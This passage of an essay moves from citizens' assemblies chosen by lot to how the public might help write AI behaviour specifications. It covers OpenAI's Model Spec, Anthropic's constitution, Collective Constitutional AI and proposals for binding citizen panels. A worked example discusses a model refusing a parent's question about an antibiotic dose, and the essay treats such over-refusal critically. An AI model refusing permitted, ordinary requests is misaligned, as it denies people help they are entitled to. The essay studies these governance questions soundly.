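Critics have suggested a smaller role for chambers chosen by lot. Reviewing Landemore's work, Jan-Werner Müller concluded that they could be useful without abolishing elections. In a passage quoted in *Mueller on Landemore* (Equality by Lot, 2021), he recommends them for fraught moral questions and for matters in which politicians have a personal interest, such as electoral districts, their own salaries and the size of parliament. This narrower role fits the record to date better than a general legislature does. Ireland's assembly dealt with abortion and Michigan's commission draws districts, and neither had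 to fit its decision into a national budget.

### How much power people would give them

Surveys suggest that the public is also more comfortable with a limited role for citizens' forums. In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?* (2023), Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger asked Germans to compare hypothetical forums that differed in features such as size, selection and authority. Respondents preferred advisory forums to ones that made binding decisions.

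In a survey of 15 European countries published in 2023, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found that support for citizens' assemblies was higher among people with less education, people who doubted their own political competence and people who distrusted political elites. These groups are among the least likely to volunteer when invited. A legislature that relied on volunteers could therefore include few of the people who most support such bodies, which is a good reason to pay members well or make short service compulsory.

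Most people in these surveys have never seen such a body at work, and their trust in it might rise or fall after it passed a few laws. For now, the German result is a reason not to give such a body final authority at the start. The Irish experiment on basic income supports the same conclusion, since a referendum made a decision seem much fairer to the people who lost than a citizens' assembly did. A lottery chamber would probably win acceptance more easily if voters could challenge its laws than if its decisions were final.

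## Public input into AI behaviour specifications, 2022–2026

A behaviour specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI models should act. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its version for its model, Claude, a constitution. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) count these as the only stand-alone documents that developers both publish and use to train their models.

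Both companies have asked the public what their models should do. Each consulted about a thousand people, more than took part in either of Mongolia's first two deliberative polls. But the participants mostly voted or ranked answers alone at a screen, and company staff made all the final decisions.

### How a specification shapes a model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root or system rule, and root rules mostly forbid things such as helping with catastrophic harm. Guidelines are much weaker, and a user can lift the one against swearing just by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Public input therefore matters most for the higher levels, because people who dislike a guideline can usually change it themselves.

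Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. It reads more like an essay in moral philosophy than the Model Spec does, explaining at length what honesty is and why it matters. The Model Spec pairs its rules with sample answers.

Training a model on a behaviour specification dates from 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. In this method, a model compares possible answers against written principles, and training then pushes it towards the answers that fit them better. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the current text to rank responses and to produce synthetic data (training examples written by a model). A change to one sentence of the text can therefore affect many examples.

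OpenAI also tests its models against the Model Spec, using short scenarios that cover as many of its rules as possible. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it usually writes the text up to three months ahead of what its models do. It admits that the models don't fully follow the text, because training can lag behind a revision or teach them the wrong thing. Even a panel that won a change in the text might therefore not get the behaviour it wanted, much as the Paris assembly's measures shrank after the council passed them.

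### Who can change the text

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. People outside the company can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but the process the company describes gives them no vote, veto or guaranteed answer.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The October revision added a root-level section meant to stop models encouraging emotional dependence. Later revisions mostly concerned teenagers.

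Anthropic has said less about its procedure. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside Anthropic, as well as several Claude models, and calls itself the "final authority on our vision for Claude". The outsiders included experts in law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

In January 2026, the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution doesn't settle who has to approve an amendment. He thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult, which seems right for a document in which Anthropic expects to find mistakes. He would still like the company to promise to always consult Amanda Askell, who led work on the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model, and to say so publicly if it overrules either. This would be a small version of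 Ostbelgien's duty to give reasons, although Askell works for Anthropic and Claude is its product.

### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, had members of the public write principles for a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but the technology will also affect the 42% who hadn't.

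Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

Moderators then cut the list of statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution couldn't achieve. The last category included "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. A typical participant voted on at most about one in seven of the remaining statements.

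To choose among these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and a statement's score was the estimated share of the first group who agreed multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 85% of each group agreed, it would score almost exactly that. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, it would score 0.72 and narrowly miss. Group size doesn't affect the score, so even a small group can block a statement by mostly rejecting it. This protects minorities, as Gdańsk's 80% rule did, but it also removes controversial statements. Democracy Technologies reports that 56% of participants wanted the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% didn't, so that statement failed. It was one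 of 21 examples the researchers had suggested to get people started.

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly because a text of similar length was less likely to disrupt the training. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the number of ideas in the company's document determined how many of the public's statements were included.

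Anthropic trained one model on the public principles and another on its own. The model trained on the public principles showed less social bias in nine categories and did equally well on language and maths. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe questions positively rather than refuse them. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely a model follows its principles, so these results don't show that the public got the behaviour it voted for.

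Anthropic had agreed only to train an experimental model, and it did. Democracy Technologies later noted that the public couldn't use the model and that the exercise had no direct effect on any publicly available AI.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 survey

From May 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help govern AI, The Decoder reported. Hélène Landemore was among the advisers, according to VentureBeat. Many of the teams found that people's opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, and OpenAI took this as a reason to consider how often to ask for them. The changes are also a reason to let people deliberate first, since a view that changes overnight probably wasn't very settled.

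In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to submit and rank their worries about AI safety. OpenAI joined as a "committed audience". In its written reply, OpenAI promised to explore public input but, as Democracy Technologies observed, named no specific steps.

OpenAI's largest exercise went further because it led to changes in the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Roughly a third of the participants lived in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 possible user requests, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but did not read the Model Spec itself.

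OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed more on political and sexual content and on criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%. The ranker was also trained on human preference data, which could bring its rankings closer to people's than the text alone would. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret the same text differently.

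Staff turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. They used a model to look for patterns, suggest new wording and test whether the ranker then agreed with people more often. A researcher also read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Both sets of proposals went to OpenAI's internal reviewers but not back to the participants, so nobody checked whether the participants wanted these changes.

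OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both summarise what happened to three of the proposals.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | The old wording was unclear |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
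| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

OpenAI had already intended to allow erotica at some point, and the adopted change only clarified an existing rule. The real conflict between the company and the people it consulted was over tailored political content, and the company's view prevailed. OpenAI published its reasons, which many governments have not done for their panels, but it was not obliged to.

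Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released, in *CoVal*, about 15,000 criteria that the survey's participants had rated or written, labelled as the participants' views and not OpenAI's. Some can't be reconciled. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another to explain the Islamic context. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on the criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two answers only a little over 60% of the time. Any single default will therefore disappoint a lot of people, however many a company consults.

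### Meta's forums

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is the only one of the three companies to have used deliberative polling. It held a Community Forum on generative AI on 28 and 29 October 2023 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which also worked on Mongolia's deliberative polls.

Of the three, the forum had the best method for finding out what informed people think, but its results were the least connected to a text. A deliberative poll doesn't produce a joint document. McMullan and Frazier also don't count Meta's acceptable-use policy as a behaviour specification, so Meta had no equivalent of the Model Spec to amend in line with the participants' conclusions.

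| | Chosen by lot? | Deliberated? | Who wrote the final text? | Company obliged to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Apparently not; a survey company matched a sample to the population | No; they voted on statements online | Researchers, from participants' statements | No; Anthropic agreed only to train an experimental model |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Apparently not; OpenAI recruited people in 19 countries | No; they ranked answers individually | OpenAI's staff | No, though it gave reasons |
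| Meta's forum, October 2023 | Yes, if it followed the usual method | Yes, over two days | Nobody; a poll measures opinions | No such duty reported |

### Why the companies keep the final decision

OpenAI's main argument is that its participants judged one conversation at a time. Someone may find one persuasive message tailored to one voter harmless, but the company has to consider what happens when a model can write millions of them. Reviewers also asked whether a model could reliably tell what a user intends, and whether OpenAI could put a change into practice. The company adds that nobody can keep track of all of a model's behaviours and their consequences, so specialists from many departments have to check each revision.

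These are good objections to adopting survey answers directly, but weaker objections to outside decision-makers in general, because a panel could hear the same specialists and spend several weekends on the trade-offs. OpenAI itself says that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input.

Citizens' assemblies may also be too slow to consider changes to the Model Spec. The average assembly takes longer than the three months or so by which the spec runs ahead of OpenAI's models. But the release notes list no revision between December 2025 and August 2026, so at least some changes could have waited for an assembly.

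McMullan and Frazier note that AI behaviour specifications, unlike legal constitutions, don't come from a democratic process that shows people's consent, and that no independent body settles disputes over what they mean. Huang and colleagues, five of whom worked at Anthropic, describe a growing consensus that developers shouldn't decide alone how their models behave. Yuval Shany, quoted in University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and gave the public no version suited to the public's needs.

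The companies' own statements support some of this criticism. OpenAI writes that "no single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and one of the Model Spec's main principles is that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. Both statements are hard to reconcile with a procedure in which one company's employees approve every change.

McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment protects much of a behaviour specification as speech, so a US law dictating its values would probably fail in court. They compare such a law to a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1974. In their view, a government could still require companies to publish their specifications, or refuse to buy models whose specifications it disliked. A law that forced a company to adopt a citizens' panel's wording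 would presumably face the same objection, but the objection wouldn't apply if the company chose to bind itself.

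## How binding panels could revise an AI behaviour specification

None of the companies that have consulted the public about their models promised to adopt what people told them. Several researchers have proposed procedures that would give the public more power. The proposals differ on who would write the text and how binding it would be.

### Four proposals

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) sets out the most ambitious plan, a global constitution for AI written in three stages, each slower than the last. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then deliberate online, with AI facilitators, to improve the draft. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed their conclusions into a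 global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

Landemore says the result would not bind anyone as a treaty does. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke against violators. The declaration took decades to gain that influence, and companies revise their specifications every few months, so her plan suits broad principles better than individual clauses. She also admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that models tend to lose some of the moral diversity in what people tell them.

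Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a process that would work within one country and cover public and private models above some threshold of influence. After a campaign of public education, anyone could contribute ideas. A small group of experts, policymakers and interested parties would write the text in private, then voters or an elected body would ratify it. The plan gives citizens chosen by lot no fixed role. But Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests using minipublics, and says the institution that adopts the rules should have to follow their proposals or justify departing from them. He also wants scheduled amendment cycles and a right to petition for changes.

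*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out "Democracy Levels" rather than a single procedure. The levels rank how much power an organisation has handed over, and the table applies them to a rule on medical questions.

| Level | How the rule gets made |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer writes it alone |
| 1 | A public process gives advice, which the developer interprets as it likes |
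| 2 | The process produces finished wording, which takes effect unless the developer uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | The wording binds the developer, if it is feasible and within the agreed subject |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically, for example before each major release |
| 5 | Public bodies also decide when and how to run such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public principles at about Level 1. They add that Anthropic later used one of those principles to train a model it released, which is more than it had promised to do in the experiment.

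*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) is written for countries that build their own models, with Denmark as the example. It proposes that the specification record disagreement. A provision is "settled" if deliberation produces agreement. It is "contested" if informed people still disagree about values and the disagreement is between social groups, not just individuals. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, all drafted by the same body so that the losing side doesn't get worse wording. A provision is "underdetermined" if the specification deliberately leaves a matter open, for instance because two countries' laws conflict.

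A model could respond to a contested provision by describing the range of views, using the main version as its default, or passing the question to a person. These options work well for questions of opinion but help less with refusals, because a model asked for the dose of a medicine either gives it or doesn't.

### What "robust against 50% bad actors" means

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated their process to see whether hostile citizens could wreck it. They conclude that it survives even if half the citizens are bad actors, but that conclusion depends heavily on an assumption about developers.

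The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers, all assumed to be honest, hold 25 seats, and citizens chosen by lot hold the other 25. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose a provision, which is either harmful or harmless, and the committee admits it if at least half its members vote for it. Honest members judge correctly 85% of the time, while bad members vote for harmful provisions 95% of the time. A run passes if at least 90% of the provisions in the final text are harmless.

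When bad citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs passed as long as no more than 55% of citizens were bad. The limit was 80% when they instead flooded the committee with false claims that provisions were contested, and 65% when they mixed the two attacks.

The honest developers explain much of this. If half the citizens are bad, the committee will have 12 or 13 bad members, and under the paper's probabilities a harmful proposal will average about 17 of the 25 votes it needs. Raising that average to 25 would take about 22 bad members. That is 88% of the citizen seats when developers hold the other half of the committee, but only 44% of a committee made up entirely of citizens. Some runs fail with a smaller share of bad citizens, because an unlucky draw can seat more of them and some harmful proposals pass by chance. With 60% bad citizens, the typical text was still 98% harmless,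 but more than a quarter of runs failed.

The researchers' own tests with different numbers of developers also support this. When at least three quarters of citizens were bad, the median text was entirely harmful if developers held a quarter of the seats and entirely harmless if they held three quarters.

The simulation shows that a large honest bloc can protect a committee from hostile citizens. It does not cover a developer that wants to weaken a clause, which is the main risk when the developer is bound by the result. Its bad actors also never coordinate, although those in a real campaign would. People can also disagree about a medical rule without being bad actors.

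The results on workload are more useful. The committee could handle 20 items a round, but 20 new proposals arrived each round, on top of any challenges to existing provisions. Even with no bad actors, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, so a real procedure needs someone to choose which issues a panel will take up.

### An illustration: when should a model refuse a medical question?

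The following procedure is an illustration with an imaginary clause and imaginary votes. Most of its numbers come from panels that governments have run, and it divides the work among several bodies, as Bouricius's plan for a legislature does.

Suppose a developer's specification tells its model to refuse every question about the dose of a prescription medicine. A father writes at night that his daughter needs her antibiotic, but the label is smudged and the pharmacy is closed. The model tells him to ask a doctor. Many parents would like it to be more helpful, but others worry about wrong doses and deliberate overdoses. For simplicity, everyone in the example lives in one country.

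| Stage | Members | Time allowed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standing council picks the issue | 24 | 4 weeks | 16 |
| A drafting panel writes a clause | 100 | 18 weeks, including recruitment | 60 |
| The developer answers | – | 6 weeks | – |
| A ratifying panel decides | 700 | One weekend, within 6 weeks of the answer | 55% |

**Choosing the issue.** The council has the same size, terms and two-thirds rule as Ostbelgien's, and its members are former panel members. Anyone can suggest an issue without collecting signatures, as Ostbelgien now allows. The developer can suggest issues but, unlike Mongolia's ruling party, can't keep one off the agenda.

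**Drafting.** The drafting panel has 100 members and meets for five weekends, modelled on Ireland's assembly, where 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion. Doctors, pharmacists and patients give evidence. Between weekends, the developer's engineers, who have no vote, try out draft wording on a test model and show members how its answers change. As in Paris, such help could turn into pressure to give up ideas, so the panel publishes each idea it drops and why. It also has its own technical advisers, to avoid relying on a few experts as the Michigan commission did.

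The panel's draft tells the model to ask about the patient's age, weight and other medicines, then give the standard dose from an official source. The model should still refuse if the user wants to exceed the maximum dose or seems to be considering self-harm. Members also write 40 sample questions with the answers they expect. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares models to judges, who apply general words to cases nobody foresaw and use earlier cases as a guide. The samples would guide the model as earlier cases guide a judge.

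The draft needs 60 of the 100 votes, and absent members count against it, as they did in Gdańsk. A 60% threshold would have let through the Irish assemblies' proposals on same-sex marriage (backed by 79% of members) and abortion on request (64%). It would have stopped the proposal on the minimum age for presidential candidates (50%), which voters rejected. Here 71 members vote for the draft. Most of the others want the model to refuse all questions about children's doses, and the panel records their wording as a minority version.

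The developer has six weeks to answer the draft, the most that committees in Ostbelgien usually take. It can accept the draft, oppose it with reasons or propose its own text, as the Swiss government can with a citizens' initiative. If it misses the deadline, the draft goes forward unchanged. The Irish government's deadline had no such consequence. In this case, the developer objects that its model can't check a child's weight and proposes a text that covers only adults.

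**Ratification.** A new panel of 700 spends a weekend comparing the texts. Mongolia brought 669 people together for its first poll, so a meeting this large is possible, at least with a state's help. In an ideal random sample of 700 the margin of error is about 4 points, so 55% is a fairly clear majority. Members first choose between the drafting panel's text and the developer's, then vote on whether the winner should replace the existing clause. The drafting panel's text wins the first vote by 420 to 280 and the second with 406 votes, or 58%. The text now binds the developer at Level 3, though at Level 2 the developer could still veto it.

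A public vote would probably make the decision seem fairer, as it did in the Irish experiment, but few people would study a clause on doses.

The whole procedure can take 34 weeks, or nearly eight months. If training then lags behind the text for as long as OpenAI says it sometimes does, the father could wait almost 11 months for a different answer.

### What a developer lacks that a state has

A state can draw a panel from a population register, but a developer has only a list of accounts, which omits people who are affected by its models but don't use them, such as the daughter in the example. Selecting phone numbers at random might work better. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes how Taiwan's digital ministry recruited 447 people by text message in 2024 to discuss online investment scams that used deepfakes. After members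 weighed the trade-offs, support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points. Nearly nine in ten wanted platforms to detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the government had put members' concerns into law. Taiwan could do this because it had one population to draw from and a government ready to act.

Most developers have users in many countries. A global panel of 1,000 people, with seats in proportion to population, would on average include less than one Dane. A drug may also need a prescription in one country but not in another. Abiri doubts that people everywhere will accept a single text, and suggests a general one with local additions. Each country could then decide which medicines the father's clause covers.

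A government that disapproves of contraception could use a local addition to tell the model to refuse questions about it. Beltoft and colleagues would leave conflicts between legal systems unresolved and have the model obey whichever law applies. That gives governments a lot of power over what people can learn, so the general text should limit what a local addition can restrict.

A developer may release several models while one panel does its work, so an amendment should apply to every model released after a set date. Older models are harder to change because, as *Public Constitutional AI* notes, developers can't keep retraining models already in use. The evidence can also go out of date. A panel might ban dose advice because the current model makes too many mistakes, and the next model might make hardly any. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind for a fixed period, such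 as two years, which would force a review of the rule.

The developer also holds information that the panel needs, such as how often its model refuses medical questions and how often it gets doses wrong. It has some good reasons to keep its records secret. Users' conversations are private, and Frazier (2026) warns in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that detailed accounts of training could help people subvert it. An independent auditor could read the records in confidence and answer the panel's questions, so that members wouldn't have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

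Even a willing developer may not get its model to follow the new clause. Frazier notes that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, acknowledge that their models can depart from their stated principles. An outside tester could put the 40 sample questions to each new model in many phrasings, add questions the developer hasn't seen, and report the results to the standing council. If the model gave the expected answer 70% of the time, the council would at least know that the amendment had only partly worked.

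### Urgent changes and protected clauses

A developer can't wait eight months to act if its model starts telling parents to give ten times the right dose of a medicine. Ovadya and colleagues count emergencies as a reason to aim for a lower level of public control. The developer should be able to change the relevant clause the same day. It should be free to loosen the clause as well as tighten it, because a refusal during a mass poisoning could lead to deaths, though a power only to add refusals would be easier to police.

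The change could expire after four months unless two thirds of the standing council voted to renew it, which they could do only once, for another four months. That leaves just enough time for the full procedure. If the ratifying panel hadn't approved the change by then, it would lapse, and the developer couldn't bring it back under another name for a year. Stanger describes a similar rule under which small AI systems run by libraries and other local bodies would shut down after a set term unless the community renewed them. The developer would also have to publish its reasons within a week, although it could show the details of a security flaw to the council alone until it had fixed the flaw. These periods are only guesses, because no panel in the record has tested similar ones.

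The developer's power to make urgent changes to the specification shouldn't cover the procedure for revising it. Otherwise, the developer could rewrite that procedure in a day, as Mongolia's parliament did with its amendment law.

Some clauses need more protection than a clause on antibiotics. Beltoft and colleagues treat human rights and hard limits on a model's behaviour as settled from the start. In their simulation, a fifth of newly settled provisions also become "core" and nobody can challenge them again, so a harmful provision that became core would be permanent. They accept that a real system might allow some review.

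It would be safer to make such clauses very hard to change, but not impossible. A panel could, through the usual procedure, strengthen a ban on helping people build biological weapons. Weakening the ban would need the developer's consent and a Swiss-style double majority, meaning a majority of all members and a majority within most participating countries. Countries with a reliable electoral roll could hold a public vote instead of a panel.

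The developer shouldn't control the list of protected clauses, or it could stop the panels from changing the rules on any awkward subject. Adding a clause to the list should take the same double majority as weakening one. In the medical example, a protected clause on self-harm would stop any panel from instructing the model to tell someone who says they want to die what dose would be lethal.

### Who could make the developer comply

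Frazier asks what gives any process the right to bind a private company. The simplest answer is the company's own consent, but the company may later withdraw it.

| Instrument | Who could enforce it | How the developer could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | No court; staff, customers and journalists can object | Announce a new policy |
| Contract with an independent body | The other party, by suing | Pay damages or let the contract expire |
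| Company charter | Usually directors or shareholders | Amend the charter, unless an outsider has a veto |
| Licence | A regulator, with fines or a suspension | Lobby for easier conditions or leave the country |
| Statute | Courts, and anyone the law allows to sue | Challenge the law or lobby for its repeal |

Facebook's Oversight Board shows what can go wrong when a company sets up its own overseer. The company created the board in 2020 to rule on disputed posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its overseer also decides what the overseer can review. The company may not have broken any binding rule, though, because according to Ovadya and colleagues it is bound by the board's rulings on individual posts but not by its policy advice. An AI developer could likewise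 give panels the final say over a few minor clauses of its specification and keep control of the rest.

A contract between the developer and an independent foundation looks like the best option that needs no new law. The foundation would run the lotteries and could sue if the developer refused to publish a ratified clause. The developer should pay several years' costs in advance, because Oregon's citizen review had no reliable budget and has stopped meeting. A court might award only damages, and the harm from a missing clause is hard to price, so the contract should specify the amount. Writing the procedure into the developer's charter would add protection if any change to it required the foundation's consent. Without that veto, enforcement would depend on shareholders, who might want to drop the procedure.

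Public bodies could also use their purchasing power. A health service, for instance, could buy models only from developers that followed the procedure. In the United States, this might avoid the free-speech objection that McMullan and Frazier raise to laws dictating a specification's values.

A licensing requirement would apply to developers that don't volunteer. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would test models before release. Developers would eventually have to pass its tests before deploying a model. The body could also check whether developers had answered their panels. But the plan covers cyber, biological and deception risks, and Stanger objects that it would give the public no voice. The body would be modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry pays for its own regulation, so it might also be slow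 to punish the companies that fund it.

Statutes would work best for a public model like the proposed Danish one, because the state could order its own agency to comply. For private developers, a legal duty to publish a specification and answer a panel would be easier to defend and enforce than a duty to adopt the panel's words. A judge can quickly establish whether an answer arrived on time, but finding out whether a model follows a clause takes many test questions, and a court could hardly order retraining every time the model failed. Any instrument should impose duties that an outsider can check, such as publishing the clause, running the agreed tests and correcting failures in the next release.

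### The case for developers and elected governments

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the arguments for letting the public choose a model's values and find gaps in several. One argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, if each of the 700 ratifying members had a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. If each had a 45% chance, the majority would be wrong more than 99% of the time. But members who have heard the same briefing aren't independent, and the theorem could also support a vote among pharmacologists, with better odds of a right answer. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, which is awkward for people who want a vote because they doubt there is one.

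Another argument is that a developer coerces its users by imposing its values on them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that proponents must show both that this is coercion and that a democratic procedure could correct it when experts couldn't. The father can phone a doctor or try another chatbot. Stanger thinks switching is harder than that, because users can't take their history with one company's model to a rival. If so, a right to move that history would help more directly than a panel. It would also let companies keep offering different rules, which a single ratified text for every developer would prevent.

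Developers also have to deal with the consequences. If the panel's clause led to a child's overdose, the family would probably sue the company rather than the 406 people who voted for it. Ovadya and colleagues agree that lay people shouldn't make technical decisions, but point out that many choices about AI depend on values. Pharmacologists should decide what the right dose is, but they have no special claim to decide how much risk of misuse is worth accepting so that parents can get an answer at night.

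Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies. That supports starting at Level 2, since nobody has tried this procedure. The developer would keep a veto for about the first two years, but would have to explain each veto publicly. If it vetoed nearly every proposal, people would at least know that the panels had no real power.

Elected governments have a stronger claim than developers do. They already regulate medicines, their laws apply to every company in the country, and voters can remove them. A company could also point to its panels as proof that it doesn't need regulating, even if it ignored what they said. Beltoft and colleagues call this "participation washing" and admit that it is hard to design against.

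Ovadya and colleagues answer that governments are slow, some are undemocratic and none can regulate the whole world. These are good reasons for developers to begin without waiting for a law, but they don't entitle a company's panel to overrule a democratic parliament. If parliament decided that only doctors and pharmacists may advise on doses, that law would have to take precedence over the father's clause, even though 58% of the ratifying panel had voted for it.
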